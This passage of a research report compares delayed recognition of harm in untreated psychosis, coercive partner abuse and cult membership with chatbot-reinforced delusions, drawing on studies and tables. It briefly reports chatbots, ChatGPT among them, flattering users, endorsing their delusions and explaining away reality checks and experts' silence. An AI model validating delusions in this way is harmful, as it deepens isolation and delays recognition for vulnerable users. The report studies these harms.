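Participants in these experiments couldn't consult their earlier answers, but chat logs preserve what a user wrote at the time. The choice-blindness results show people accepting a false account of an answer they gave minutes before, so users would probably accept an accurate record of what they wrote months ago.

Knowing what you used to think may not change what you think now. Greenwald (1975) compares two attempts to make people more aware of their earlier attitudes. Snyder and Ebbesen had people think about their initial attitude before writing an essay, without stating it. Ross and Shulman reminded people, after the essay, of what they had said a week earlier. The two studies produced different patterns of results, possibly because their methods and timing differed. They don't settle whether a reminder helps, and writing an essay is a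 much weaker influence than months of conversation.

A log may also contain no statement of what the user believed before the chat, and people don't always tell a chatbot what they think. A user who asks the chatbot to summarise their earlier views, instead of rereading their own messages, may get a flattering version and accept it, much as Hall and colleagues' participants accepted the altered form.

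The user also has to want to look at the log. Brooks could have scrolled back to his first question about pi at any time, but he stopped believing because of Gemini's assessment. The Danish man whose log showed ChatGPT endorsing his delusions connected the two after reading a newspaper article. In both cases the log was most useful once something else had raised a doubt, or when someone who didn't share the belief read it.

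## Untreated psychosis: slow onset and late treatment

Chat logs go back only a few years, but psychiatrists have measured delays in treating psychosis for decades. A person with psychosis loses touch with reality, usually through delusions (false beliefs) or hallucinations such as voices, and many people live like this for months before they get help. Researchers call this delay the duration of untreated psychosis (DUP) and measure it from the first psychotic symptoms to the first suitable contact with services or treatment. The delay matters because patients who wait longer tend to have worse symptoms and a lower chance of remission.

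Untreated psychosis is probably the best-measured example of a distorted belief coming to light late. *What is the duration of untreated psychosis worldwide?* (Salazar de Pablo, Aymerich and colleagues, 2023) pooled 369 studies covering 57,715 people in a first episode of psychosis. Nothing comparable exists for chatbot users, whose hospital records often don't mention the chatbot.

### How researchers date the start

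Clinics record the end of the untreated period, which studies define differently, for example as the first contact with a mental health service, the first antipsychotic medication or admission to hospital. Nobody records the start, because no clinician has met the patient yet. Researchers have to work it out later from interviews or case notes.

Kaminska, Hodgekins and colleagues (2024), in *Associations between rural/urban status, duration of untreated psychosis and mode of onset*, dated the onset of psychosis for 155 people aged 14 to 35 in the East of England. All had entered an early-intervention service, a specialist team for first episodes of psychosis, between 2013 and 2015. The researchers defined onset as the first time a patient had a delusion, a hallucination or another marked psychotic symptom for at least a day. Two of them separately dated onset in a random sample of 20 records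 and agreed fairly well (kappa = 0.75).

The rule is precise, but any such boundary is partly arbitrary because vaguer changes usually come first, in a phase called the prodrome. Nkire, Kinsella and colleagues (2024) report on 205 first-episode patients in two rural Irish counties in *What is the duration of untreated psychosis worldwide?*, a reply to the paper by Salazar de Pablo and colleagues. Whichever diagnoses they included, the prodrome lasted longer than the untreated psychosis, so DUP covered less than half of the average time between the first noticeable change and treatment. They call the line between the two phases a "subjective threshold". The choice of diagnoses mattered even more, with median DUP ten times as long for patients with schizophrenia as for patients with any psychotic diagnosis.

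Salazar de Pablo and colleagues found no definition of duration of untreated psychosis (DUP) in 40% of the studies they reviewed. DUP also can't show when patients recognised that they were ill, since many start treatment before they recognise it.

### Fast and slow onset

In the East of England the median DUP was 129 days, but it varied enormously with the speed at which symptoms had developed.

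| Type of onset | Symptoms developed over | Patients | Median DUP | Range for the middle half of patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acute | Up to a month | 55 | 17 days | 8 to 30.5 days |
| Gradual | One to six months | 36 | 103.5 days | 83 to 142.5 days |
| Insidious | More than six months | 64 | About 617 days | 333.5 to 945 days |

(The paper gives the last median as 619.5 days in its abstract and 616.5 in its table.)

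People whose psychosis developed gradually typically went untreated for about 20 months, compared with two and a half weeks for those who fell ill suddenly, probably because people notice sudden changes. Kaminska and colleagues suggest that people whose behaviour changes abruptly seek help sooner, or have others seek it for them.

However, part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers formed the groups. A patient whose symptoms developed over more than six months before treatment must generally have gone untreated for more than six months. A man whose psychosis would have taken a year to develop fully, but whose sister got him to a doctor in the third week, would probably have been placed in the acute group. In the last column of the table, the delays for the middle half of patients in each group fall almost exactly within the time limits that define the group, so the two measures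 may partly reflect the same thing.

Dating onset by hindsight could widen the gap further. After two years of worry about her son, a mother who is asked when his illness began may pick out an odd remark that she ignored at the time as the first symptom. A mother whose son fell ill three weeks ago has much less to reinterpret. Families can also forget the earliest signs, which makes the illness seem to have started later than it did. Kaminska and colleagues, who had only the notes, warn that recall affects estimates of DUP even when researchers interview patients directly.

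These problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The median for insidious onset is more than a year longer than the six-month minimum in its definition. Living with relatives wasn't enough to prevent the delay, since 48 of the 64 patients with an insidious onset did.

The delay between onset and treatment can be short when a patient's behaviour alarms other people. *First Episode Psychosis in Patients Aged 18 to 30 Admitted Involuntarily* reports a median delay of two weeks among 123 patients. These patients are a selected group, because doctors rarely detain people whose delusions don't cause alarming behaviour.

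### How much of the delay comes after someone asks for help

Estimates of the typical delay differ widely from place to place. *Pathways to mental health services for young people* (MacDonald, Fainman-Adelman and colleagues, 2018) reports medians from 8 to 70 weeks. In the studies that Salazar de Pablo and colleagues pooled, the median was 14 weeks and the mean was 42.6 weeks. The mean is about three times the median because a minority of patients wait for years, and describing only the typical patient leaves them out.

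Patients cause only some of this delay. Ten of the studies that MacDonald and colleagues reviewed divided it into the time before the first request for help and the time between that request and treatment. The time after the request was longer in six studies, the time before it was longer in three, and the two were equal in one. In a North Carolina study of 20 patients, about 34 weeks passed between onset and recognition, and another 63 between recognition and treatment.

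The division depends on whether a study counts relatives as a source of help or, like most, only professionals. If a woman tells her mother in March that she is hearing voices and sees a doctor in September, a study that counts relatives attributes those six months to the search for care, while one that counts only professionals attributes them to her reluctance to seek it.

The delay also depends on local services. *Don't turn your back on the symptoms of psychosis* (Connor, Birchwood and colleagues, 2016) reports that most of the delay in Birmingham arose within mental health services. In Montreal, by contrast, patients took a median of 6.5 weeks to seek help and then only 1.2 weeks to reach the specialist team.

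### The patient is often the last to know

For *Service user and carer experiences of seeking help for a first episode* (2011), Tanskanen, Morant and colleagues asked 21 patients and nine carers in north London what had happened before treatment. Eighteen patients said that for a time, from a few weeks to several years, they had not seen their experiences as a mental health problem. Eleven remained unaware of their psychosis until they met mental health services. One of them, a 34-year-old woman, went to her doctor for a sick note and mentioned some experiences that seemed to her "perfectly normal". The doctor was alarmed and referred her.

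Six others gradually accepted that they were mentally ill, generally as the symptoms became unmanageable. The remaining four knew that they needed help but thought they had a different problem. One man kept calling an ambulance because he believed he was having a heart attack.

All the carers Tanskanen and colleagues interviewed came to see that their relative needed help and tried to persuade them to get it. The researchers conclude that families and others often recognised the problem first. The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect, because the carers were not related to the patients in the study, so the researchers couldn't compare two accounts of the same illness. Both groups were also recalling events after treatment had begun.

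Nineteen of the 21 patients said friends, relatives or partners had encouraged them to seek help. Most of these patients therefore heard objections from other people, which chatbot users often don't, but the objections still didn't lead to quick treatment.

### Why insight fails

Insight can be partial. A person can know that something is wrong without seeing it as mental illness, as the man who called the ambulances did, or can accept a diagnosis and still believe the voices belong to real people. Psychiatrists have proposed several causes of poor insight, which may apply to different patients or combine in one.

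Psychosis may damage the ability to judge one's own condition. Neurologists see something similar after some strokes, when a patient with a paralysed arm sincerely insists that it works. If psychosis has a comparable effect, it impairs the judgement a person needs to notice the illness.

Denial is another possible explanation, since patients may fear the consequences of admitting to psychosis. Fifteen of the London patients had worried about stigma, and some feared that doctors would lock them up. Eight had disguised their symptoms. People who hide a symptom must have some idea of how it looks to others, so part of what doctors record as poor insight may be unwillingness to disclose symptoms.

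Some people don't know what psychosis is like. One 20-year-old said of his symptoms, "I thought everyone got them." Others put theirs down to stress, lack of sleep, drugs or a religious experience, which are reasonable guesses for someone who has never heard psychosis described.

A delusion can also lead a person to dismiss anyone who questions it. A man who believes his family is plotting against him may take their concern as part of the plot. Thirteen of the London patients had withdrawn from other people in response to their symptoms, which left fewer people to question what they believed.

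How to shorten the delay depends on its cause. Public education might help the 20-year-old, but it would do little for a patient who can no longer see that the information applies to him.

### Why relatives miss a slow change

Relatives have their own innocent explanations. The London carers had blamed teenage rebellion, drugs, stress, physical illness or the person's character. When one mother asked around, people told her that her son sounded like a normal teenager. Each explanation is usually right, and when an illness develops slowly, there is no particular day on which it stops being plausible. Five of the nine carers said that even after carers had become worried, nobody sought help until there was a crisis.

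People are also better at recognising some symptoms than others. Erritty and Wydell (2013), in *Are Lay People Good at Recognising the Symptoms of Schizophrenia?*, gave short descriptions of symptoms to 88 British adults who had never studied psychology at an advanced level. For hallucinations, 87.5% agreed that the description implied mental illness, compared with 71.6% for suspiciousness, 43.2% for showing less emotion, and 21.6% for saying very little. When the illness develops slowly, the family may see only symptoms like these last two for a long time.

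Real families probably do worse than these percentages suggest. The descriptions told readers what the person believed, for example that "some very powerful people intended to harm him", whereas a father might see only that his son has become guarded and doesn't want to talk.

Health professionals can also miss psychosis when patients describe only physical complaints. Six of the London patients had seen professionals who did not at first recognise it, often for this reason. One 19-year-old told his doctor about burning feelings and trouble breathing, and went home with asthma inhalers.

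### Attempts to shorten the delay

Governments and health services have tried for more than 20 years to find people with psychosis sooner, with modest results. *Psychosis Mental Health Campaigns* (Straub, Pemberton et al., 2026) reviewed 14 public campaigns, 12 of which measured the duration of untreated psychosis (DUP). Six of the 12 had no significant effect on DUP, four shortened it, and two shortened only parts of the delay or shortened it only for some patients.

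| Place | What the campaign did | Median before (weeks) | Median during (weeks) | Significant fall? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | Advertising, brochures to every household, training for doctors and teachers | 26 | 6, later 14 | Yes |
| Louisiana | Talks, billboards, social media | 26.4 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Hong Kong, adults | Television, radio and a less stigmatising Chinese word for psychosis | 25.7 | 13.3 | Yes |
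| Birmingham | Awareness campaign and a direct route into care for ages 16 to 25 | 10.1 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Camden and Islington | Workshops for staff outside health care | 19.1 | 16.6 | No |
| Montreal | Talks for potential referrers | 17.7 | 15.6 | No |
| Ontario | Posters, pamphlets, television and radio | 22.8 | 32.5 | No |

The campaigns defined DUP differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

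Norway's campaign is the most famous success, but its later results are less consistent. The median duration of untreated psychosis fell from 26 weeks to 6 in the first two years, then rose to 14 in the next two while the campaign was still running. After the campaign stopped, the median was 15 weeks, and when it resumed, the median was 14. It then reached 25 weeks in 2007–08 before falling to 8. The campaign may well have helped, but something else evidently affected the delay too.

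Most of the other successes are also simple before-and-after comparisons. Louisiana's result is based on 29 patients seen during the campaign. Birmingham's result is stronger because it had a comparison area without the campaign, where the median rose from 4.5 to 11.4 weeks.

Only two of the 12 campaigns measured DUP in a randomised trial, and neither shortened it overall. In New York, online advertising left the mean almost unchanged, at 28.0 weeks compared with 29.2. In the other trial, which trained British family doctors, patients reached the specialist team a median of 8.7 weeks after first asking for help, compared with 25.9, but they did not start medication significantly sooner.

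Teaching staff at community organisations to spot psychosis made no clear difference in Camden and Islington. The result is particularly discouraging because patients from the same service had given good reason to try this. Nine of those interviewed by Tanskanen and colleagues said that such staff had overlooked or ignored their difficulties. One recalled that her priest noticed something was wrong and tried to avoid her.

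Straub and colleagues note that a campaign can raise the duration of untreated psychosis (DUP) early on by finding people who would otherwise never have reached care, so Ontario's longer delays don't necessarily mean that the campaign made matters worse. For example, if a clinic has ten patients who each waited four weeks, and a poster brings in two more who have each been ill for three years, the mean rises from 4 weeks to 29, although the poster made nobody wait longer.

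Broader reviews, which include specialist services as well as campaigns, find a small effect at best. *Can We Reduce the Duration of Untreated Psychosis?* (Oliver, Davies and colleagues, 2018) pooled 16 controlled studies. Their conference abstract reports a reduction of 0.12 standard deviations, with a margin of error that just includes zero. *Duration of Untreated Psychosis and Outcomes in First-Episode Psychosis* drew on 33 studies and found a reduction of 0.17 standard deviations, with a margin of error that excludes zero. The two estimates are close, and the second is clearer mainly because it draws on more data. The second review also found that early-intervention services improved patients' quality of life and employment, so they are worth having even if they don't find people much sooner.

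Worldwide, the mean duration of untreated psychosis fell from 58.5 weeks in studies published in the 1990s to 35.4 weeks in those from 2021 and 2022, but the median did not clearly fall.

### How far this applies to chatbot users

Some chatbot users have psychosis, and the concept of duration of untreated psychosis (DUP) applies directly to them. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. Six weeks after he started an antipsychotic, he had improved only a little, and his parents reported that he had grown more secretive and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Doctors can thus identify psychosis before they learn what is helping to maintain it.

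For other users, the comparison holds best for the reasons behind the delay. They too may lack insight, withdraw from people who might object, and have relatives who can explain the change away. Unlike most people with psychosis, they may also have a chatbot that agrees with their delusion all day. Augustin and colleagues summarise work that likens chatbot and user to a *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and each confirms it for the other.

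Many users never meet the criteria for a psychotic disorder, though. They rarely hallucinate, and *Playing with the dials of belief* reports that the quiet symptoms of schizophrenia have been uncommon in the published cases too. Without hallucinations, the sign the public recognises best, their families may see only somebody excited about a project. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes how a "spiritual awakening" can badly destabilise users even though nobody regards it as mental illness.

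Age is another difference. Many early-intervention services have taken only patients up to 35 or 40, though England raised its limit to 65 in 2016. Micky Small was 54 when she waited on a beach for her soulmate, so she would have been too old for the East of England study.

Users can also recover without the treatment that psychosis usually needs. Allan Brooks gave up his belief after consulting a second chatbot, before he had seen a therapist. If a researcher measured his case as duration of untreated psychosis, from onset to first formal help in July, the result would be two to three months, even though he had stopped believing for most of that time. For users like him, the time from onset to recognition is the better measure. Nobody knows how common such quick recoveries are.

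The DUP figures therefore can't be used as estimates for chatbot users in general, but they show how long the slowest cases can take to surface. Three quarters of the patients with an insidious onset took more than 11 months to reach the specialist service. If even a minority of chatbot harms develop that slowly, many of those that began in mid-2025 could be missing from the Human Line data, which end in February 2026.

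## Abusive relationships and high-demand groups: recognition after leaving

Illness accounts for part of the delay in psychosis, but healthy people can also live in a harmful situation for years without seeing it as harmful. Some have a partner who dominates them. Others belong to a high-demand group, often called a cult, which asks for extensive commitment and regulates its members' beliefs, contacts and daily life. Many people who leave say they understood what had been happening only once they were out.

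### Why no single act looks like abuse

The best-known account of how one partner dominates another is *Coercive Control* (2007) by the American sociologist Evan Stark. Police and courts had mostly dealt with domestic violence one assault at a time, and Stark argued that they were missing the main harm. In many abusive relationships, one partner combines violence and threats with isolation and rules about everyday things such as money, clothes and phone calls, until the other has little freedom left. Some of these relationships involve no physical violence. In *The Measurement of Domestic Abuse*, Hester, Walker and Myhill (2023) quote Stark's description of a pattern of behaviour that takes away the victim's liberty and seeks "to strip away their sense of self".

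Most acts in the pattern could have an innocent explanation. A man who rings his girlfriend every lunchtime may miss her. He may have good reason to dislike one of her friends, or offer to run the household budget because he is better at it. The abuse lies in how such acts fit together and in what happens when she refuses, but she experiences them one at a time. One survivor Hester and colleagues consulted had mistaken her partner's constant surveillance for care. Another did not realise that her husband was keeping her at home by picking a fight whenever she was due to go out.

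Outsiders can miss the pattern for the same reason. England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime in 2015, but *The Use of Chemical Control Within Coercive Controlling Intimate Partner Violence* (Walker, Hester and McCarthy, 2023) says that police officers still largely respond to individual incidents. Similarly, anyone who had read only the message in which ChatGPT called Allan Brooks's remark "incredibly insightful" would have seen a bit of flattery.

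Not everyone accepts Stark's approach. According to Hester and colleagues, Walby and Towers argue for counting physical assaults and grading their seriousness, because all physical violence between partners can be seen as controlling. Counts of assaults are easier to compare than judgments about a pattern. But the survivors said they would find it difficult or impossible to count the assaults in a single year, and a count would miss abuse in relationships without physical assaults.

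For *Timelines of psychological, physical and sexual intimate partner violence* (2025), McLindon, Kyei-Nimakoh and colleagues asked 815 Australian women to reconstruct the course of an abusive relationship from the previous five years. The women dragged behaviours and events onto a line with 15 points, in the order they first appeared. Nearly a third placed only psychological abuse on the line.

| Event | Average position on the line | Women who placed it |
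| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner isolated her from others | 4.65 | 58.0% |
| Partner controlled her daily life | 4.87 | 50.4% |
| Partner insulted or humiliated her | 5.36 | 67.1% |
| They married or moved in together | 5.86 | 32.5% |
| Partner hit her or tried to | 6.03 | 38.0% |
| She left or tried to leave | 8.38 | 46.1% |
| She sought help or told someone | 8.48 | 34.8% |
| She realised that things would not change | 9.28 | 48.8% |

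The isolation and control typically began before the couple lived together, and the women sought help late. The positions show the order of events but not the time between them, so the gap between isolation and telling someone could be weeks or years. The order also varied widely from woman to woman, and the averages for leaving and seeking help are too close to show which usually came first. The last row also doesn't show exactly when a woman recognized the abuse, because she may have known about it for a long time and hoped that her partner would stop.

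The women also identified the early signs in hindsight. When McLindon and colleagues asked for the first sign that something was wrong, a woman could name an act that had seemed loving at the time. In one of the smaller interview studies that McLindon and colleagues review, a survivor said of the gradual change, "you don't notice it, it's like boiling water". In others, women changed their view of the relationship when physical violence began, when their partner threatened them, when friends or family stepped in, or when they came across information about abuse. James also recognised his delusion through information, when he read about Brooks.

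Information helps only people who come across it and see that it applies to them. Lagdon, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Public Understanding of Coercive Control in Northern Ireland*, asked 1,292 adults whether they had heard of coercive control. About 63% said they knew what it meant, 20% had heard of it but were unsure what it meant, and 16% had never heard of it. Those who had never heard of it tended to be younger, poorer and less educated. The 63% figure is self-reported, and knowing a term is easier than applying it to one's own marriage. Anthony Tan knew about a death linked to a companion chatbot but did not connect it with his own use of ChatGPT.

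### How long people wait before telling anyone

*Victim help-seeking patterns and how they can inform future support services* (Trafford and Le, 2025) reports how long abuse by a partner had gone on before victims spoke to someone. The data come from a July 2021 survey of 2,048 adults in Germany by the polling company YouGov, in which 420 said that a partner had at some time controlled, coerced or threatened them.

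Trafford and Le report that, of the 316 people who said whom they had told, 56% had endured the behaviour for up to a year before speaking. This figure excludes those who had told nobody. The table includes all 420 people.

| When they first spoke to someone | People | Share of all 420 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within a year | 180 | 43% |
| After one to two years | 29 | 7% |
| After three years or more | 63 | 15% |
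| Never | 87 | 21% |
| Did not know or would not say | 61 | 15% |

Fewer than half are known to have told anyone within a year. Nine people had waited more than ten years. Among those aged 55 or over, 29% had told nobody, compared with 10% of those aged 18 to 24. Older people may be more reluctant to talk about abuse, and some may have been describing relationships from decades ago, when they had fewer sources of help.

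The respondents had most often confided in friends (149 people) and family (126). Only 65 had told a health service and 39 the police. People who had told friends had spoken up sooner than the other respondents, while people who had told a health service had spoken up later. Trafford and Le scored the delay on a scale where 3 stands for seven to nine months, 4 for ten to twelve months and 5 for one to two years. The average was 3.1 for those who had told friends and 4.3 for everyone else. It was 4.5 for those who had told a health service and 3.6 for everyone else.

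YouGov asked only once about the delay before telling someone, not separately for each person told, so the figures for friends and doctors compare different people. They don't show that a typical victim tells a friend first and a doctor several months later. Someone with close friends may tell them early and never need a doctor's help, while someone whose partner has driven her friends away may have only a doctor to tell.

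Trafford and Le also found that people who spoke up sooner had shorter abusive relationships, and they suggest that early help can shorten the abuse. It may well do so, but part of the link would exist even if early help had no effect, because someone whose abuse lasted six months cannot have endured five years of it before telling anyone.

These are delays in disclosure. Some respondents may have recognised the abuse in the first week and kept quiet because of shame, money, fear or their children. Trafford and Le discuss all of these reasons, but their survey had no question about them. It also counted only people who agreed that a partner had behaved in a "controlling, coercive or threatening" way. Anyone who still thought of that behaviour as love or ordinary bad temper would have said no, so the survey probably left out many of the people who take longest to recognise abuse.

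### Asking about behaviour

A woman who thinks of her marriage as difficult will probably say no if an interviewer asks whether her husband abuses her, but she may say yes if asked whether he reads her messages. Surveys of domestic abuse therefore list specific behaviours and let the researchers decide what counts as abuse. Hester and colleagues recount how general crime surveys, which were not designed to measure domestic violence, badly underestimated it. Surveys that listed violent acts produced much higher estimates, and those that also asked about non-physical control produced higher ones still.

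The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which covers about 34,500 people a year, takes this approach. It asks, for example, whether a partner has denied the respondent a fair share of the household money. In 2020 the Office for National Statistics commissioned Hester and colleagues to review the questions, which they showed to 11 survivors, six women and five men.

The survivors thought even a list of behaviours would have failed to identify some of them as abused. One woman said all the listed behaviours applied to her, but "before I had fled, I wouldn't have recognised any of those at all". Others would have answered no because the wording was too direct. "I couldn't say I was stopped from seeing friends", one man explained. "I stopped myself". Abusive partners usually criticise the friends, ask questions after every visit and sulk until seeing them is more trouble than it's worth, rather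 than forbidding it outright.

A list can also wrongly identify people as abused. The same man pointed out that in many households one partner has firm views on how to do the housework. He thought the question should be about inspection and the fear of getting it wrong.

Hester and colleagues conclude that surveys should give more weight to impact, such as fear or changes in one's own behaviour, because survivors found it easier to recognise how they had felt than what their partner had done. Such questions are hard to design. In an earlier trial, the statistics office gave half its sample nine new questions on coercive behaviour and five on impact, which produced considerably lower estimates of abuse than the three questions they replaced. The new questions may have excluded people who were not victims, missed people who were, or both.

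The evidence from the survivors is also limited, because it comes from only 11 people, recruited through support charities, who were guessing how they would have answered years earlier. A stronger test would ask people the same questions while they are still in the relationship and again after they have left.

The same approach would suit a survey of chatbot users. Asking "Has a chatbot harmed you?" would miss nearly everyone who still believes what the chatbot told them. Researchers could instead ask users whether a chatbot has told them they have a special mission, whether they hide the conversations from their family, and how many nights in the past month they stayed up to continue one. A lonely student or a novelist might report some of these signs without having been harmed, so researchers would still need to decide how many signs indicate harm.

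### How high-demand groups hold their members

Much of the writing on cults draws on a 1961 study by the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. He interviewed people who had been through "thought reform", Communist China's political re-education programme. Lifton described an environment in which others controlled what people could hear and say. People were expected to be morally pure and to confess constantly, they were taught jargon that cut off further thought, and they had to put doctrine above their own experience. Clinicians later saw the same features in religious and political groups, although most of these groups lack the Chinese state's power to imprison people.

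More recent research has moved from what groups believe to how they treat their members. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues, 2026) lists six strategies from this work: isolating members, controlling information, controlling their personal lives, abusing them emotionally, teaching an absolute system of belief, and presenting one authority as unique and extraordinary. Members get involved gradually. Someone goes to an introductory meeting, then a seminar, then a residential course, and at each stage taking another small step is easier than objecting.

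The sociologist Janja Lalich, who had belonged to a radical political group, coined the term "bounded choice" for decisions that feel free and make sense to a group's member given what she believes. Suppose a group asks a member for her savings. If she believes that only its leader can prevent a catastrophe, handing over the money is sensible, and nothing prompts her to question the decision. The idea fits some chatbot users well. Once Brooks believed that he could break encryption, warning security agencies was the responsible thing to do.

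Other writers say that the person changes as well as their beliefs. On this view, a member under prolonged stress develops a "pseudo-identity" that suits the group and covers the earlier self. *Working with cult survivors*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, includes the account of a woman who had been "feisty, flirtatious" and sometimes depressed before she joined. By the time she left, she was timid, cried a good deal and was terrified of stepping out of line. If someone has changed that much, she no longer has the perspective of her earlier self, which would have been the best one for judging the change.

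The concept of a pseudo-identity is hard to test, however. People change for many reasons over ten years, and the woman in the BACP account applied the term to herself only afterwards. The concept also assumes an earlier self to cover up, which makes little sense for people born into a group. The simpler claim that members can change a great deal without noticing doesn't depend on a true self and a false one. Researchers could check this claim in chatbot users by comparing how they describe themselves in their first and latest conversations.

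### Years inside, and a time in between

Former members who take part in research have often spent much of their lives in their groups. In *Being in-between*, Hadding, Semb and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 Swedes who had belonged for an average of 16 years, seven of whom had been born and raised in a group. In a Spanish survey of 101 former members of 27 groups, the average was almost ten years. These figures don't measure discovery latency, because membership may be harmless at first and people may have doubts long before they leave. They are also a poor guide to how long the average recruit stays. Most groups have a high turnover, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, and someone who left after a month is unlikely to volunteer for a study of former cult members.

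In the Spanish survey, about 61% of those who gave a clear answer about how they got out had left after thinking it over by themselves, and 25% after advice from relatives, friends or a professional. Groups had expelled most of the rest. Among their reasons for leaving, the former members gave most weight to disillusionment, which included discovering deceit, seeing leaders break their own rules and watching prophecies fail. Family members' efforts mattered least on average, and 42% said that these had played no part in their leaving, but 25% said that they had been completely decisive.

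Most of these people had therefore noticed something wrong before they left, but doubt did not necessarily make them leave immediately. CREST describes how members can overlook the first signs of a problem, and how having a spouse, children or a home in the group, or broken ties outside it, makes leaving harder. *Cult membership* (2017), based on interviews with 31 former members, compares membership with addiction, partly because both can persist despite the harm they cause. Members who are trying to become better people may also see doubt as a stage in their own development. Similarly, ChatGPT treated Brooks's requests for a reality check as a sign of his sanity.

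Recognition was still incomplete after people left. Hadding and colleagues' interviewees described a time "in between", when they had left the group physically but not psychologically. One was afraid of being killed on the spot whenever she criticised the group. Another took a very long time to accept that not everyone outside it was evil. Some harmed themselves, drank heavily or attempted suicide. Several could not explain where they had been. "You cannot even find language for what you have been through", one said, and another told people she had gone to boarding school.

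Most of the 11 became better able to seek help after this period, but Hadding and colleagues don't say how long that took. Many former members never seek professional help. Among 61 former members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American religious movement, 62% had never had any counselling, although they had left nearly eight years earlier on average. Researchers who rely on first contact with a health service will miss people who never seek help.

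Those who do seek help may meet a professional who knows little about abusive groups. Tinelli and colleagues surveyed 232 Italian psychologists and found that few had much formal training on the subject, although nearly half had worked directly with people from such groups. Like the doctors who did not ask about chatbots, a psychologist may treat the anxiety without recording its cause.

### Whether former members are reliable witnesses

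Nearly everything in the previous paragraphs comes from people who left and now disapprove of the group. Scholars of new religious movements have long objected to relying on their accounts. An article in Psychiatric Times suggests that clinicians are more comfortable with the word "cult" because they are more likely to see the people who were harmed.

The first objection is to "brainwashing", the popular idea that groups can take over a person's mind. The British sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies, and found that most people who attended its workshops never joined, so its techniques were not irresistible. Most people who do join eventually leave, usually without anyone rescuing them. Barker argues that people join for reasons that make sense to them, much as they join other religions.

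The second objection is that leaving a group can change how people remember it. The American sociologist David Bromley and his colleagues called the public accounts of former members "atrocity tales". Someone who has left a group after ten years has to explain those years to their family, an employer and themselves, and "They manipulated me" is easier to live with than "I believed it". In the 1970s and 1980s, some former members had also been through deprogramming, in which relatives had them seized and held while someone argued them out of their beliefs. According to this argument, deprogrammers and anti-cult organisations taught them to describe themselves as victims. Other sociologists add that distress after leaving may be grief for lost friends and community, so it does not prove earlier abuse.

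If these scholars are right, the date when someone "recognised" the harm may only be when they adopted a new story about their past. The same could be true of a chatbot user who "recognises" harm after reading an article about AI delusions.

Late recognition of harm doesn't depend on brainwashing, so the objection to brainwashing, though largely sound, doesn't rule it out. Tinelli and colleagues note that people with doubts tend to leave early, which makes the remaining members more alike and more inclined to conform. A group can lose nine recruits out of ten and still strongly influence the one who stays. Similarly, hundreds of millions of unharmed chatbot users are no evidence that the few who develop delusions were immune to influence.

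The Spanish researchers tested part of the objection about memory. If counsellors had taught former members to feel abused, those who left after outside advice should have described their groups as more abusive than those who left without it. On a scale from 28 to 140, where scores above 81 indicate an abusive group, both sets of former members averaged 102.46. Contact with a cult-awareness organisation also made almost no difference to the scores. Fifty of the former members filled in the questionnaire again, on average 15 months later, and gave very similar answers.

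This is good evidence that counselling is not the main source of the complaints. It is weaker evidence that the complaints are accurate, because a mistaken memory can be stable, and everyone in the survey had already identified as a former member of an abusive group. The researchers also asked 24 psychology students to answer as they imagined a former member would. The students put far more emphasis on unhappiness and family problems as reasons for joining, so the real members were not simply repeating a stereotype. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they blamed manipulation, which sceptics think former members learn to do after leaving.

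Current members aren't neutral witnesses either. They often appear well adjusted, but if their group punishes complaint, they will say they are content whether or not they are. Researchers who interview members with the leaders' cooperation have as much of a selection problem as clinicians who see only former members who left in distress.

The memory experiments complicate Bromley's argument. The students Wolfe and Williams tested remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it had been. Former members who made the same error would recall doubting all along and date their recognition too early. But people who expect to have changed can exaggerate the change, and a story of captivity and escape encourages this exaggeration. The former members in *Cult Experience*, the study of the Church Universal and Triumphant, rated the group as abusive but remembered seeing nothing abusive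 about it before they joined. They had not projected their present opinion all the way back, though nobody had recorded their earlier opinion for comparison. A researcher therefore can't correct such dates by moving them all in one direction.

Former members' accounts are probably more reliable about events than about causes. Some of Hadding and colleagues' interviewees said that adults had locked them up or starved them as children, or that a leader had separated them from their parents. Siblings, neighbours or school records might confirm such events, and a new worldview is unlikely to make someone report them falsely. Former members can much more easily reinterpret whether the group caused their later depression, or when their belief stopped being a free choice.

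### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

All three situations involve isolation, which removes the people most likely to object. In the Human Line data, relatives described isolation in 84% of their accounts. A chatbot does not lock its user in or read their messages to other people, but the survivors also described stopping themselves from seeing friends, so this difference is smaller than it looks. An abusive partner usually causes the isolation, whereas the direction of cause is less clear with a chatbot, because people may turn to it when they are already isolated.

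A high-demand group presents its leader as the one reliable source of truth and controls what members can read. Chatbot users may also come to rely on a single source, but they can still use the rest of the internet, and Brooks could get a second opinion just by opening Gemini. Someone in a closed community may have no second opinion available, and someone born there may never have heard one. This is a reason to expect chatbot users to recognize harm sooner, if they look for other opinions. But they may still rely on the chatbot to interpret what they find, as Brooks did when ChatGPT explained away the experts' silence.

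The comparison is weakest when the harm comes from validation. Abusive partners and high-demand groups may begin with affection and praise, but they later criticise. Hadding and colleagues' interviewees were told that their unhappiness was their own fault, and survivors of abuse describe partners who made them doubt their own judgment. Both the interviewees and the survivors often felt afraid, guilty or worthless well before they could say why. A user whose chatbot calls him a genius every day may feel better than he has in years, and so lack the discomfort that might have made him suspicious. In this respect, a delusion encouraged by a chatbot could be harder to recognise than an abusive marriage.

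This also limits what survey designers can borrow from abuse research. Hester and colleagues want to ask people how the abuse made them feel, but a question about fear or low self-esteem would miss a user who is being harmed but feels happy. Questions about what he has stopped doing, such as sleeping, working or seeing friends, should work better.

People risk far less by leaving a chatbot than by leaving an abusive partner or a cult. Someone who leaves an abusive partner may lose their home or immigration status, and McLindon and colleagues cite research in which violence worsened as women began to resist or tried to leave. A former cult member may lose every friend they have. A chatbot user can close the app safely, but they may lose a companion they love and a mission that gave their life meaning, and they have to admit that the past few months were a mistake. Some have already lost a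 marriage, which makes this harder to admit.

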